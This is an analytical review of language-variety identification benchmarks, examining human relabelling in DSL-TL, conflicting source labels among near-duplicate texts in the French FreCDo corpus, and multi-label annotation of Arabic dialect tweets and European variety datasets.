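DSL-TL has 12,900 extracts from newspaper articles, each one to three sentences long. The Portuguese and Spanish extracts come from the DSL Corpus Collection. The English ones come from True News, so they cannot be used to measure how many of the 2014 English labels were wrong. Using the source labels, the team took 2,500 extracts for each variety of Portuguese and Spanish and 1,500 for each variety of English. That makes 13,000, but the final dataset lacks 47 Portuguese and 53 Spanish extracts, and the paper does not explain why.

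The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, and they lived in the six countries concerned. They were supposed to choose a variety if the extract had at least one feature of that variety, and "both or neither" if it had no features of either variety or the same number from each. The third option therefore covers indeterminate extracts, but it does not distinguish those with no features of either variety from those with conflicting features. *dsl ml*, the website of a 2024 competition, notes that this option does not extend easily beyond two varieties.

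Three annotators labelled each extract. The team accepted a label if all three chose it, or if two chose it and it matched the source label. This settled 6,426 extracts. Two more annotators then labelled each of the other 6,474, and the team accepted a label if three of the five chose it, or if two chose it and it matched the source label. These two conditions conflict when three annotators answer "both or neither" and the other two give the source label, and the paper does not say which condition took priority.

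The team paid 3 to 5 US cents per annotation, so the roughly 51,600 annotations cost between $1,550 and $2,600 before Amazon's fees. The 2014 benchmark had 13,000 test sentences, so human labels for its test set would have cost about the same, if enough speakers of languages such as Slovak and Malay had been willing to work at that rate. Labelling the training data as well would have cost about twenty times as much.

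Zampieri and colleagues call DSL-TL the first human-annotated dataset for language variety identification and, to the best of their knowledge, for language identification in general. The general claim is wrong, because *Overview of the GermEval 2020 Shared Task on Swiss German Language* describes 10,000 tweets that native speakers had sorted into Swiss German and other languages, with the label INDIST for indistinguishable cases. The claim about varieties is also doubtful if Arabic dialects count, because Zaidan and Callison-Burch had published work with crowd-annotated Arabic dialect data by 2014. DSL-TL may still be the first such dataset to cover national varieties of several languages.

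### How many source labels changed

The paper gives the final number of extracts with each label, but not how many extracts changed labels. Comparing these counts with the even draw gives a minimum for the number that changed.

| | Portuguese | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by source label | 2,500 Brazilian, 2,500 European | 2,500 Argentine, 2,500 Castilian | 1,500 American, 1,500 British |
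| Final variety labels | 3,023 Brazilian, 1,317 European | 1,211 Argentine, 2,131 Castilian | 1,540 American, 1,081 British |
| Final "both or neither" labels | 613 (12%) | 1,605 (32%) | 379 (13%) |
| Final total | 4,953 | 4,947 | 3,000 |
| Fewest moved to the other variety | 523 (11%) | 0 | 40 (1%) |
| Fewest labels changed in all | 1,136 (23%) | 1,605 (32%) | 419 (14%) |

No source label was "both or neither", so the label changed for all 613 Portuguese extracts that human annotators labeled that way. At most 2,500 of the 3,023 extracts they labeled Brazilian had a Brazilian source label, so at least 523 had a European one. In total, at least 1,136 Portuguese extracts changed label.

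The true numbers could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If annotators changed 200 British labels to American and 200 American labels to British, the final counts would not change. The Spanish counts can be explained without any extract's label switching from one country to the other, but the paper prints one extract whose label did.

If the annotators were right, an extract that moved from European to Brazilian had the wrong source label. An extract that moved to "both or neither" may well have come from the country on its label, but its wording does not show this. For Spanish, the minimum consists entirely of extracts that moved to "both or neither", so it is not evidence that a third of the source labels named the wrong country. The Portuguese figure is stronger evidence of wrong source labels, because almost half of the minimum consists of extracts that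 the annotators assigned to the other variety.

The share of labels that changed also varied by country. More than half of the Argentine labels changed (at most 1,211 stayed the same), as did at least 46% of the European Portuguese labels and 28% of the British ones, but every Brazilian and American label could have stayed the same. One possible reason is that Portuguese newspapers republish Brazilian text more often than Brazilian newspapers republish Portuguese text. Another is that annotators in Brazil saw nothing foreign in extracts without regional markers and labelled them Brazilian instead of choosing "both or neither". Zampieri and colleagues do not report how many annotators came from each country, so it is hard to judge between these explanations.

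### What the annotators used as evidence

The annotators could also record the word or name that had influenced their decision. The Spanish example of a changed label mentions *legisladores del PSOE*, "legislators of the PSOE", the Spanish socialist party. Its label changed from Argentine in the source to Castilian, with *PSOE* recorded as the evidence. The name indicates the sentence's subject rather than its language variety, since an Argentine newspaper reporting on Spanish politics would also use it. A newspaper in Spain would probably be more likely to write *diputados* than *legisladores*, so the source label may have been right.

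In the English example, silhouettes are on display "around the county". Its label changed from British to "both or neither", which seems reasonable because Britain and the United States both have counties. The labels of the three Portuguese examples did not change. One is about the football club Athletic Bilbao and contains *equipa*, a good marker of European Portuguese.

*Findings of the VarDial Evaluation Campaign 2023* (Aepli, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2023) describes "both or neither" as the label for a text with no clear marker, "either linguistic or named entity". Annotators could therefore choose a variety label because of a place or party name without necessarily breaking the rules. The target category then becomes the country a text brings to mind instead of the variety it is written in, so the topic words that helped programs in 2014 can also skew human labels.

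Most of the labels cannot be checked against recorded evidence. Annotators supplied markers for 3,386 extracts (2,378 in Spanish, 738 in Portuguese and 270 in English). At least roughly 83% of the Portuguese variety labels and 90% of the English ones have no recorded marker, although the definition requires at least one feature. The annotators may have seen markers without recording them.

The labels are not independent of the source either. When two annotators agreed with the source label and a third did not, the source label acted as a deciding vote. "Both or neither" always needed three human votes, because no source label had that value. If the annotators had guessed among the three options, nine of the 27 possible combinations of the first three answers would have settled a label, and seven of those nine would have confirmed the source label. Careless work therefore tended to preserve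 source labels, and a plain majority vote would probably have changed more of them.

There is a reasonable case for using the source as the deciding vote. It is evidence of where a text came from, and combining it with two human opinions may give a more accurate label than adding a third, hurried opinion would. But because the source helps determine the resulting labels, they are a poor independent check on it.

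Aepli and colleagues refer readers to the dataset paper for annotator agreement, but that paper reports no kappa or similar statistic. The first round settled 50% of extracts, compared with 33% if everyone had guessed, which gives a rough idea of agreement. Lopetegui and colleagues had three Cuban volunteers label 1,762 tweets as Cuban, not Cuban or impossible to identify, and all three agreed on 56% of them. Agreement on DSL-TL was apparently lower, since its 50% also includes two-to-one votes that matched the source label. Low pay may have reduced agreement by encouraging people to work quickly. At five cents per extract, a worker would earn $18 an hour by spending ten seconds on each, but only $3 by spending a minute.

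### Programs tested on the new labels

Zampieri and colleagues trained several programs on DSL-TL. One test used all nine labels, including "both or neither" for each language, and the other used only the six varieties, without the "both or neither" extracts. The naive Bayes programs compare how often short runs of characters occur in each category, and the adaptive version also learns from the test texts it classifies most confidently. mBERT and XLM-R are language models trained in advance on text in about a hundred languages. All scores are F1, and the first two columns are macro averages.

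| Program | Nine labels | Six labels | Portuguese "both or neither" | Spanish "both or neither" | English "both or neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.501 | 0.794 | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.222 |
| Adaptive naive Bayes | 0.503 | 0.799 | 0.121 | 0.345 | 0.179 |
| Naive Bayes with added 2014 sentences | not tested | 0.803 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| mBERT | 0.540 | 0.755 | 0.082 | 0.455 | 0.303 |
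| XLM-R | 0.536 | 0.780 | 0.000 | 0.448 | 0.214 |
| XLM-R trained further to identify languages | 0.529 | 0.772 | 0.000 | 0.436 | 0.233 |

The difference between 0.799 and 0.803 means little, since the six-label test had only about 1,000 extracts. The "both or neither" scores are based on even fewer extracts. If the random split kept the overall proportions, the Portuguese test set had about 60 of them, and naive Bayes correctly labeled about eight.

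Zampieri and colleagues attribute the low scores to a lack of features specific to this class. That is part of the explanation, because a program has to recognise the class by the absence of evidence for either variety. The labels may also be inconsistent, if one annotator chose "both or neither" for an unmarked extract and another chose the more familiar variety. The class was probably hardest to learn in Portuguese because it was rare and its boundary with Brazilian Portuguese was unclear.

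The "both or neither" label in Spanish reflects something in the text. Lopetegui and colleagues trained a Spanish language model on the source labels alone, then ranked the training extracts by the model's average confidence in its own answers. Among the 500 extracts with the lowest confidence, 63% had the human label "both or neither", compared with 38% of all training extracts. The model was not trained on that label, so its uncertainty and the annotators' must partly have had the same cause.

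Leaving out the third class also makes the remaining classes easier. For adaptive naive Bayes, the F1 for Argentine Spanish rose from 0.512 to 0.797, because the program could no longer confuse Argentine extracts with indeterminate ones. Zampieri and colleagues consider the six-label test more important because they think "both or neither" matters much less in practice. But a program in use would also receive indeterminate texts, since nobody would have removed them first. The six-label score is best read as performance on texts that people have already judged identifiable.

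Four teams entered a 2023 competition based on DSL-TL. Aepli and colleagues report that the best programs trained only on DSL-TL reached a macro F1 of 0.532 on nine labels and 0.760 on six, below the organisers' baselines of 0.540 and 0.799. *Two-stage Pipeline for Multilingual Dialect Detection* (Vaidya and Kane, 2023) describes the program that won among teams allowed to use outside resources, with scores of 0.585 and 0.856. The program first identified the language and then passed the extract to a model specialised in it. All entries did poorly on the Portuguese "both or neither" label, where the highest F1 was 0.163, according to *Using Ensemble Learning in Language Variety Identification* (Găman, 2023).

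Vaidya and Kane suspect that the "both or neither" label was hard because extracts with that label lack dialect words and words tied to a place, such as "Yankees" or "Oxford". If they are right, some of their program's success on the other labels came from recognising places, which the annotators were also allowed to do. Agreement with these human labels therefore does not prove that a program has learned the language variety.

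Zampieri and colleagues expected larger language models such as GPT-4 to struggle with varieties unless they had further training. *It's the same but not the same* (Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues, 2025) partly supports this with a multiple-choice test of nine models. All nine identified the Spanish of Spain best, and only GPT-4o could recognise the range of seven varieties. But the questions were about particular words and grammatical forms, not news extracts, and much stronger models have since appeared.

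### Why the 2014 scores are not comparable

In 2014 the best programs matched 95.6% of the Portuguese labels and 91.0% of the Spanish ones, but only 52.4% of the English ones. The order is reversed on DSL-TL. If the test extracts have the same mix of varieties as the whole dataset, the published recall figures imply that the best six-label accuracy was about 88% for English, 84% for Spanish and 75% for Portuguese. A program that labelled every Portuguese extract "Brazilian" would have scored about 70%.

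The lower Portuguese scores do not show that programs had become worse at Portuguese, because the labels are different and so is the selection of test items, with indeterminate sentences included in the 2014 test. The programs also had much less training text, about 3,500 extracts each for Portuguese and Spanish and 2,100 for English, compared with 40,000 training and development sentences for each pair of varieties in 2014. Adding the old sentences improved naive Bayes only from 0.794 to 0.803, but this is weak evidence that the amount of text mattered little, because those sentences had source labels and some may have trained the program to contradict the annotators. The English texts also come from a different collection.

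### The Spanish ceiling

The best program in 2014 matched 91.0% of the source labels, which is higher than the annotators' findings would suggest is possible from evidence about the variety alone. If 32% of Spanish extracts are indeterminate and half of these come from each country, a program that uses only such evidence can expect to match at most 84% of the source labels, by the formula 1 − u/2, where u is the indeterminate share.

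One explanation is that the annotators missed markers. Lopetegui and colleagues looked at the two "both or neither" extracts on which their model was most confident. One contains *auto*, the usual word for "car" in Argentina, where people in Spain say *coche*, and they suspect that the annotators made a mistake. A program can also use differences that few readers would call markers. For example, newspapers in Spain use the compound past tense (*ha dicho*, "has said") more often than Argentine ones do. A single instance is weak evidence, but a program trained on thousands of sentences can learn that the tense makes Spain more likely.

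The other explanation is that programs used topic and source cues. The second extract that Lopetegui and colleagues examined supports this. The model classified it as Argentine mainly because of the words *Argentina*, *Rosario* and *Marcelo*, two of which are place names. Names could account for much of the seven-point gap, since removing them in 2015 lowered the score of Goutte and Léger's program on Spanish by 4.2 points. Two extracts cannot show which explanation applies more often, especially since both are extreme cases.

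The 84% ceiling is uncertain, because the 38% that Lopetegui and colleagues found in the training data would lower it to 81%. A random split would almost never produce a figure so far from the overall 32%, so the released labels may not match the published counts exactly.

The assumption of an even split matters more. Argentine labels fell by 1,289 and Castilian labels by only 369. If no extracts moved from one country to the other, more than three quarters of the indeterminate ones came from Argentine newspapers. A program could then learn that a text with no sign of Spain is probably Argentine, and the ceiling would rise to about 93%. If the indeterminate extracts did split evenly, the annotators must have moved at least 430 others from Argentine to Castilian, and the ceiling would fall to about 75%. A score of 91.0% is therefore possible without topic or source cues, but only if very few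 extracts switched countries and the program recognised nearly every marker.

The Portuguese counts conflict more clearly with the 2014 result, because the conflict does not depend on how the indeterminate extracts split. At least 10.6% of the extracts have a European source label and a Brazilian human label. A program that labelled all of these Brazilian could match at most 89.4% of the source labels, but the 2014 winner matched 95.6%. If the two samples are similar, the winner must have labelled more than half of such extracts European.

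Either the annotators were wrong about many of these extracts, or the program recognised Portuguese newspapers by something other than their language. The names of Brazilian clubs misled both readers from Portugal in the sentence about Bruno Neves, and the annotators could have made other errors in the same way. If the newspapers had republished Brazilian articles, the annotators would be right and the program would have repeated mistakes in the source labels. Rereading the extracts that changed from European to Brazilian, with the names hidden, and recording a marker for each decision could settle the question.

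## Copied texts with conflicting labels: the French corpus, 2022 to 2023

Annotators find doubtful source labels by reading texts one at a time, but copied texts allow an easier check. When a Belgian and a Swiss website publish the same paragraph, the two copies have conflicting source labels, which a computer can detect without any information about either variety. Researchers at the National Research Council Canada tried this in 2023 on FreCDo, a corpus of French-language news.

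### New websites and new topics

Găman, Domingues and colleagues (2022) collected 413,522 short texts for *FreCDo* from twelve news websites in Belgium, Canada, Switzerland and France. A text is normally three consecutive sentences from an article. They labelled each text by its website's domain, with no human annotation. An automatic tool replaced most names of people, places and organisations with a placeholder.

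The corpus uses one website per country for training, another for development and a third for testing, so models are tested on sources they were not trained on. The topics also differ, because the team searched the training sites for "war" and "Ukraine", the development sites for "Russia" and "United States", and the test sites for "global warming" and "Covid".

| | Belgium | Canada | Switzerland | France |
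|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training site | DHnet | Radio-Canada | Le Temps | CNews |
| Training texts | 121,746 | 34,003 | 141,261 | 61,777 |
| Test site | L'Avenir | Science-Presse | 24 heures | Franceinfo |
| Test texts | 15,235 | 944 | 9,824 | 10,730 |

This design prevents a program from scoring well on the test by recognising websites, but the program can still learn to recognise them. All the Belgian training texts come from DHnet, so the training data can't be used to distinguish features of Belgian French from features specific to DHnet.

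Găman and colleagues looked at which words influenced their best program in a few texts it had classified correctly. Some were dialect markers, such as *septante* and *nonante*, which Belgians and Swiss use for "seventy" and "ninety" where people in France say *soixante-dix* and *quatre-vingt-dix*. Another was *francs*, the Swiss currency, which reflects a text's topic more than its wording.

Bernier-Colborne, Léger and Goutte (2022), in *Transfer Learning Improves French Cross-Domain Dialect Identification*, found few obvious dialect markers among the word pairs that most influenced their simpler programs. Some pairs came from website boilerplate, such as *mis à jour le* ("updated on") for Belgium. The Canadian training texts were the worst affected, with only 169 distinct texts among 34,003. Two passages from a cookie notice each appeared in 6,631 texts.

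### Competition scores and random-split scores

*Findings of the VarDial Evaluation Campaign 2022* (Aepli, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a competition on this corpus. Three teams entered the closed track, which allowed only the supplied texts. Only the Canadian team entered the open track, which also allowed language models trained in advance on unlabelled text. The team's programs used CamemBERT, a French language model that Găman and colleagues had used for their baseline.

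| Program | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "Belgian" | 0.147 | 41.5% |
| Best closed-track entry | 0.344 | 49.4% |
| CamemBERT baseline | 0.397 | 55.8% |
| Best open-track entry | 0.430 | 52.4% |

The best open-track entry had a higher macro F1 than the baseline but a lower accuracy. It did worst on Canadian texts, with an F1 of 0.156. It also did badly on the 10,730 texts from France, labelling 6,794 of them Belgian and only 3,133 French. Franceinfo may resemble DHnet more than it resembles CNews in some way that has little to do with national variety, but the published results are not enough to tell.

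*Dialect and Variant Identification as a Multi-Label Classification Task* (Bernier-Colborne, Goutte and Léger, 2023) reported much higher scores. The team pooled the whole corpus and split it at random, using 85% of the texts for training, 5% for development and 10% for testing. On this split, CamemBERT reached a macro F1 of 0.832 on texts with a single label.

Bernier-Colborne and colleagues warn against comparing the scores of 0.430 and 0.832, which may differ for reasons other than the recognition of websites. The random split restored familiar topics as well as familiar websites, and it put paragraphs from the same article in both the training and test sets. The 2022 programs had also learned from single sentences but had to classify whole paragraphs.

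The shortage of Canadian text explains part of the gap. Pooling the corpus raised the number of distinct Canadian training texts from 169 to as many as 1,100, and the Canadian F1 rose from 0.156 to 0.722. Canadian French makes up a quarter of the macro F1, so its improvement accounts for about a third of the gap. The average F1 for the other three varieties also rose, from 0.52 to 0.87, so familiar websites, topics and articles together probably had a large effect.

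A later experiment on Quebec French shows more clearly that a high score on familiar sources can be weak evidence that a classifier distinguishes wording. In *QFrBLiMa*, Chaoui and Khoury (2026) trained five classifiers to distinguish Quebec French from the French of France, using about 750,000 source-labelled texts. The texts covered the same six genres for both places, including news, parliamentary debates and online discussions. On new texts from the same sources, the classifiers achieved macro F1 scores between 0.95 and 0.98.

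The classifiers then labeled 2,410 short sentences, in pairs that differed only in a regional term and the grammar around it. In one pair, someone finishes a jigsaw, called a *puzzle* in France and a *casse-tête* in Quebec. Macro F1 fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. The classifiers had learned some regional vocabulary, since the best of them gave the Quebec sentence the higher Quebec score in 72% of pairs. But most of their success on longer texts apparently came from other features.

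The new test was also harder because its sentences are short, averaging nine words, and some of its terms are obscure, such as *pomme de terre* (normally "potato") as a name for a wild berry. Still, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, identified the Quebec sentence in 94% of pairs regardless of which sentence came first.

### Finding the copies

The random-split scores were a by-product of the 2023 study, which was mainly about copied texts. The team had already noticed during the competition that some FreCDo texts appeared under more than one country's label. To find copies with small changes as well, it used this procedure:

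1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of texts.
2. Keep the pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8.
3. Among these, find the pairs with different labels.
4. Have people read a sample, to see whether the differences between the texts could be differences of variety.
5. If they rarely are, give each text in a pair the other's original label in addition to its own.

The similarity measure is

similarity = 1 − d / (n₁ + n₂)

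where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two texts in characters, and d is the number of characters one must insert or delete to turn one text into the other. Replacing a character counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, according to the documentation of the software library, RapidFuzz's *Levenshtein module*. Identical texts have a similarity of 1.

Suppose three websites publish versions of one sentence about a minister announcing new measures.

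| Text | Website | Sentence | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Belgian | *Le ministre a notamment annoncé de nouvelles mesures.* | 53 |
| B | Swiss | *Le ministre a annoncé de nouvelles mesures.* | 43 |
| C | French | *Le ministre a notamment annoncé de nouvelles mesures ce lundi matin.* | 68 |

Deleting *notamment* ("notably") and a space turns A into B. This removes ten characters, so their similarity is 1 − 10/96, or 0.90. A and C differ by 15 characters and have a similarity of 0.88. B and C differ by 25 and have a similarity of 0.77, just below the cutoff.

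A therefore receives the labels Belgian, Swiss and French, B receives Swiss and Belgian, and C receives French and Belgian. B and C do not exchange labels, even though both are near-duplicates of A. Bernier-Colborne and colleagues decided against giving all connected texts the same labels because this would treat pairs below the cutoff as if they were above it. Their choice is more cautious, but it can leave versions of one sentence with different sets of labels.

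People have to check a sample because the similarity score doesn't reflect what a difference means. If a Belgian site wrote *Le ministre a annoncé septante nouvelles mesures* and a French site replaced *septante* with *soixante-dix*, the two sentences would also have a similarity of 0.90. But the changed word would be a marker, so merging the labels would be a mistake.

### Conflicts in the corpus

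FreCDo has about 325,000 distinct texts, and comparing them all took about two days. Only 81 appeared in exactly the same form under more than one label. Some of these conflicts have little to do with language. One text was just a closing quotation mark, and it appeared 372 times in the training data under three labels.

The search for near-duplicates found 615,932 pairs, of which 6,044 had different labels. These pairs involved only 2,901 texts, because some texts belonged to many pairs. Of these texts, 74% had only one near-duplicate with a conflicting label, but one had 241, which suggests it was a website notice rather than a news report.

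Most of the conflicts were between European countries. After merging, 1,381 training texts had both Belgian and Swiss labels, 1,377 had Belgian and French, and 531 had Swiss and French. Canadian labels appeared in only 50 combinations, which is unsurprising because the corpus has so few distinct Canadian texts.

Three native French speakers, the study's authors, inspected 260 of the conflicting pairs. All three judged the same 20 pairs, and they divided the rest equally. They sorted the pairs into three categories: no difference in vocabulary, minor editorial changes, and differences that might reflect national variety. In one pair, the only difference was that the Belgian text lacked the word *notamment*, which they counted as an editorial change.

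The three annotators each judged 80 pairs alone and found potential differences of variety in 6.25% to 11.25% of them. These percentages correspond to five and nine pairs and are probably the lowest and highest individual counts. If so, the overall share was between 8% and 10%, or roughly 500 of the 6,044 pairs.

Most of these pairs probably do not show a real difference between varieties of French. The category included any pair in which one text added substantially to the other, since the extra words might contain a marker. In another example, Russian troops at a border are *présentes*, "present", in the Swiss version and *déployées*, "deployed", in the Belgian one. Both words are ordinary French in all four countries, so the difference more likely reflects an editor's preference.

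The annotators disagreed on three or four of the 20 shared pairs. Two of the annotators were from Canada and one was from France, although most of the conflicts involved Belgian or Swiss labels. They might have missed an unfamiliar regional usage, but they would easily have noticed a change from *soixante-dix* to *septante*.

The team also tried a measure based on shared word pairs, but between 36.25% and 46.25% of the text pairs it found had potential differences of variety, usually because one text had an extra sentence. The team therefore merged labels using only the character-based measure. Including the exact duplicates, 2,966 texts (0.9% of the distinct texts in the corpus) then had more than one label.

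### Training on the merged labels

Bernier-Colborne and colleagues then compared two ways of training CamemBERT. The single-label version assigned one variety to each text, and a training text with two labels appeared twice, once under each. The other version used multi-label classification, in which an item may have more than one correct label. It estimated a separate probability for each variety and returned every variety with a probability above 0.5, so it could return several or none.

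| Test texts, with merged labels | Number | Single-label macro F1 | Multi-label macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 32,236 | 0.813 | 0.824 |
| More than one label | 290 | 0.319 | 0.544 |

Multi-label training made little difference on texts with one label. The largest change was for Canadian French, where F1 rose from 0.644 to 0.690. In a parallel experiment with the original labels, F1 for Canadian French fell from 0.722 to 0.670, so both changes are weak evidence of an effect.

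On texts with several labels, the improvement was large for every variety except Canadian, where both versions scored zero. Excluding Canadian, the average F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.73. Some improvement was inevitable, because a program that assigns one label per text can find at most half the labels of a text that has two. If every text had the same two labels, an ideal single-label program would have an F1 of 0.67.

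The merging procedure also labeled the test texts, so a high score means that a program reproduced the merged labels. No one had checked whether readers in Belgium or Switzerland would accept a given text as their own variety. If the procedure wrongly merged a pair with *septante* and *soixante-dix*, a program would have to repeat the mistake to get a perfect score.

The random split also made the test easier. Nearly all the texts with merged labels have a near-duplicate elsewhere in the corpus, and each of these had an 85% chance of being in the training set. CamemBERT was therefore often trained on almost the same paragraph, with some or all of the same labels. The single-label version was trained on these paragraphs too, so the comparison between the two versions is reasonably fair. But 0.544 probably overestimates how well the multi-label version would recognise a new text that suits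 several varieties. Keeping all versions of a text in the same part of the split would give a better estimate.

### Why 1% is a minimum

When identical texts have two different source labels, a program that reads only the text must treat both copies alike. If it gives a single answer, that answer will disagree with at least one label, however good the program is. Establishing this does not require a native speaker.

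A text with conflicting labels can still contain a marker. If a French website copied a Belgian report containing *septante* word for word, the procedure would label both copies Belgian and French, although the wording suggests that the text is not from France. The annotators would probably not have noticed, because they were judging the differences between two texts, which their software highlighted.

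Conflicting labels also do not show where a text originated, and nobody can reconstruct the original articles from FreCDo's shuffled excerpts. Găman and colleagues did not investigate the writers' nationalities because they considered this too difficult for so many articles, some written under pseudonyms.

The search can find a conflict only when the corpus contains both copies, and FreCDo's design makes this unlikely. If *Le Temps* and *L'Avenir* published the same report about Covid, the corpus would probably include only the copy from *L'Avenir*, because the team searched *Le Temps* for articles about war and Ukraine. The team also sampled articles at random when a website returned too many, which could exclude one of the two copies.

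Dividing articles into groups of three sentences hides more copies. If one website adds a sentence at the top of a report, every later group starts one sentence earlier in the original text. Corresponding groups from the two versions then share only two of their three sentences. If the sentences are equally long, the groups' similarity is about 0.67, which is too low for the search to find them. When Bernier-Colborne and colleagues divided the training texts into single sentences in 2022, the number of exact duplicates with conflicting labels rose from 70 to about 1,700.

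*The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cage, Herve and Viaud, 2019) studied everything that French news media published online in 2013 and found that only 33% of the content was original. This suggests that many FreCDo texts have copies on websites outside the corpus, some of them in other countries. It does not mean that two thirds of FreCDo's labels are doubtful, since copying between two websites in France creates no conflict.

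Even a search of the whole web would miss indeterminate texts that appear on only one site, such as a report on a council meeting in Liège that no foreign website copies. Human readers can recognise such texts, which may be one reason annotators chose "both or neither" for 12% to 32% of the extracts in each language of DSL-TL.

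## When a text has several correct labels, 2023 to 2026

A journalist in Brazil or Portugal could have written *O jogo começa às nove*. If the sentence came from a Lisbon newspaper and a program classifies it as Brazilian, the benchmark counts an error. Checking the source label would not help, because it is correct. The main fault may be that the benchmark requires exactly one label. Multi-label classification allows the sentence to have both labels, and researchers working on Arabic dialects have taken this idea furthest.

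### Errors that native speakers accepted

Arabic newspapers use Modern Standard Arabic, a written standard that all Arab countries share. People write the dialects mainly on social media, so researchers often collect tweets. They label each tweet with the country its author posts from, and this label works like a source label.

Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*, argue that many of these tweets are valid in several dialects. They began by calculating the highest accuracy a program could expect if each sentence has only one label. Suppose a sentence is valid in n dialects and its label is equally likely to be any of them. Even a program that recognises all n has to pick one, so its chance of matching the label is 1/n. If pₙ is the share of sentences valid in exactly n dialects, then

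highest expected accuracy = p₁ + p₂/2 + p₃/3 + …

With two varieties, this is the same as 1 − u/2, the ceiling for a test with indeterminate sentences.

Keleg and Magdy estimated the shares by counting identical translations in four collections where translators had put the same sentences into different dialects. "Where is the station?" had the same translation in the dialects of 12 countries. The resulting ceilings ranged from 98.7% for a collection covering five countries to 93.9% for one covering 15. The true ceilings are probably much lower, because two translators may word a sentence differently even if each would accept the other's version.

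Keleg and Magdy then trained a program on tweets from NADI, a yearly competition in Arabic dialect identification. It matched 50.7% of the labels on a test set covering 18 countries. Those labels were more reliable than most, because a native speaker from the labelled country had confirmed each one. Keleg and Magdy asked seven native speakers, from Algeria, Egypt, Lebanon, Palestine, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Syria, about the tweets that the program had wrongly assigned to their own dialect.

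Speakers of seven Arabic dialects reviewed 490 supposed errors by a dialect-identification model and accepted 325 of the sentences, or 66%, as valid in the predicted dialect. The share ranged from 40% for Algerian to 79% for Syrian. When Keleg and Magdy counted the accepted predictions as correct, the macro F1 for the seven dialects rose from 0.56 to 0.72.

Only one person judged each dialect, and none of them read any tweets that they should have rejected, so it is hard to know how lenient they were. The corrected F1 also leaves out some errors, which inflates it. Suppose a tweet labeled Lebanese is valid in Lebanon, Syria and Jordan, and the program predicts Syrian. The correction counts Syrian as correct and Lebanese as missed, but it does not count Jordanian as missed, because no Jordanian had judged the tweet.

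### Asking speakers from every country about every tweet

Keleg and Magdy recommended asking people only whether a sentence is valid in their own dialect. The organisers of the next NADI competition did this (Abdul-Mageed, Keleg and colleagues, 2024, *NADI 2024*). They collected 1,120 tweets, 80 from each of 14 countries, and recruited three annotators from each of nine countries. All 27 annotators read every tweet and answered yes, maybe or no to whether a speaker of one of their country's dialects could have written it. A tweet counted as valid in a country if one of its annotators answered yes and another answered yes or maybe. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.52 among the Yemenis to 0.69 among the Egyptians.

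The organisers released 120 of the tweets for development, with labels from eight countries. Of these, 84 (70%) were valid in at least two of the eight, 23 in only one, and 13 in none.

Only three teams entered, and they had to train their programs on tweets with single labels. The best entry reached a macro F1 of 0.506, compared with 0.372 for random answers. One of the organisers' baselines returned only the most likely dialect for each tweet. Its average precision was 0.77 but its average recall was 0.18, so its answers were usually valid but missed most of the other valid dialects.

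Random answers had an average precision of 0.30, because a country's annotators accepted about 30% of the tweets on average. In the 2023 study, speakers accepted 66% of the program's supposed errors, a rate so much higher that leniency alone is unlikely to explain it.

In *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*, Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025) added three annotators each from Jordan and Saudi Arabia, bringing the total to 33 from 11 countries. They left out tweets in standard Arabic and those that no country's annotators had accepted, and grouped the countries into five regions. Of the remaining 978 tweets, 544 (56%) were valid in more than one region and 116 (12%) were valid in all five. If each tweet had a single regional label, equally likely to be any of its valid regions, even a perfect program would match at most about 69% of the labels on average.

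A tweet counted as valid in a region if it was valid in any of the region's countries, so lenient annotators in a single country could add the whole region to the tweet's labels. This may have inflated the overlap but probably did not produce most of it.

Keleg and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.28 between a tweet's length and the number of countries where it was valid, though many researchers had assumed that only short sentences are valid in several dialects. The number of countries correlated more strongly, at −0.52, with how far the tweet departed from standard Arabic.

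They also tested lists of supposedly distinctive words, which researchers use to collect and label dialect text. The Egyptian words on one list appeared in 60 tweets, but only 36 were valid in Egyptian and only 21 were valid in Egyptian alone. One of the words means "someone" in Egyptian but "limit" in standard Arabic, so it is a marker of Egyptian only when the context shows that the writer meant "someone".

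### Several labels in European languages

DSL-ML, a 2024 competition, applied multi-label classification to five datasets. For English, Portuguese and Spanish, the organisers reused the DSL-TL extracts and replaced "both or neither" with the labels of both varieties (Chifu, Glavaš and colleagues, 2024, *VarDial Evaluation Campaign 2024*). This makes sense for an extract with no markers, which readers in both countries would probably accept. But an extract with conflicting markers would also receive both labels, even though it could sound wrong in both countries.

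In the French training data, near-duplicate texts had merged labels. The organisers collected new French texts for the test and found no near-duplicates among them, so every test item has a single label. The French scores therefore do not measure whether a program recognises texts that suit several countries.

The fifth dataset covers Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian. Each item contains everything one Twitter user had posted, usually thousands of words. A single annotator had originally given each user one label. Miletić and Miletić then had people from all the regions concerned relabel the development and test items, and these annotators could give several labels. In the development set, 25 of 122 users (20%) received more than one label, as did 16 of 123 (13%) in the test set. Some writers' variety is evidently hard to identify even from thousands of words. An earlier program's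 accuracy rose by 4.1 points when Miletić and Miletić scored it against the new labels.

The last column below gives the share of multi-label items for which the program with the best macro F1 returned exactly the right labels.

| Language | Test items with several labels | Best macro F1 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30 of 300 | 0.855 | 27% |
| Spanish | 156 of 495 | 0.823 | 50% |
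| Portuguese | 59 of 495 | 0.752 | 42% |
| Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin, Serbian | 16 of 123 | 0.762 | 0% |
| French | 0 of 12,000 | 0.385 | not applicable |

A program can have a high macro F1 without identifying any of the texts that have several labels. The best program for Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian labelled none of the 16 users with several labels correctly, while one with a lower macro F1 of 0.719 got two right.

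Recent scores for the DSL-TL languages look much better than earlier ones. The language model mBERT had a macro F1 of 0.540 when Zampieri and colleagues tested it on nine labels, and an mBERT program in the 2024 competition averaged 0.81 over the same three languages. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. If annotators had chosen "both or neither" for an extract, the answer "British" used to count as wrong. It now earns credit for the British label and loses credit only for omitting the American one.

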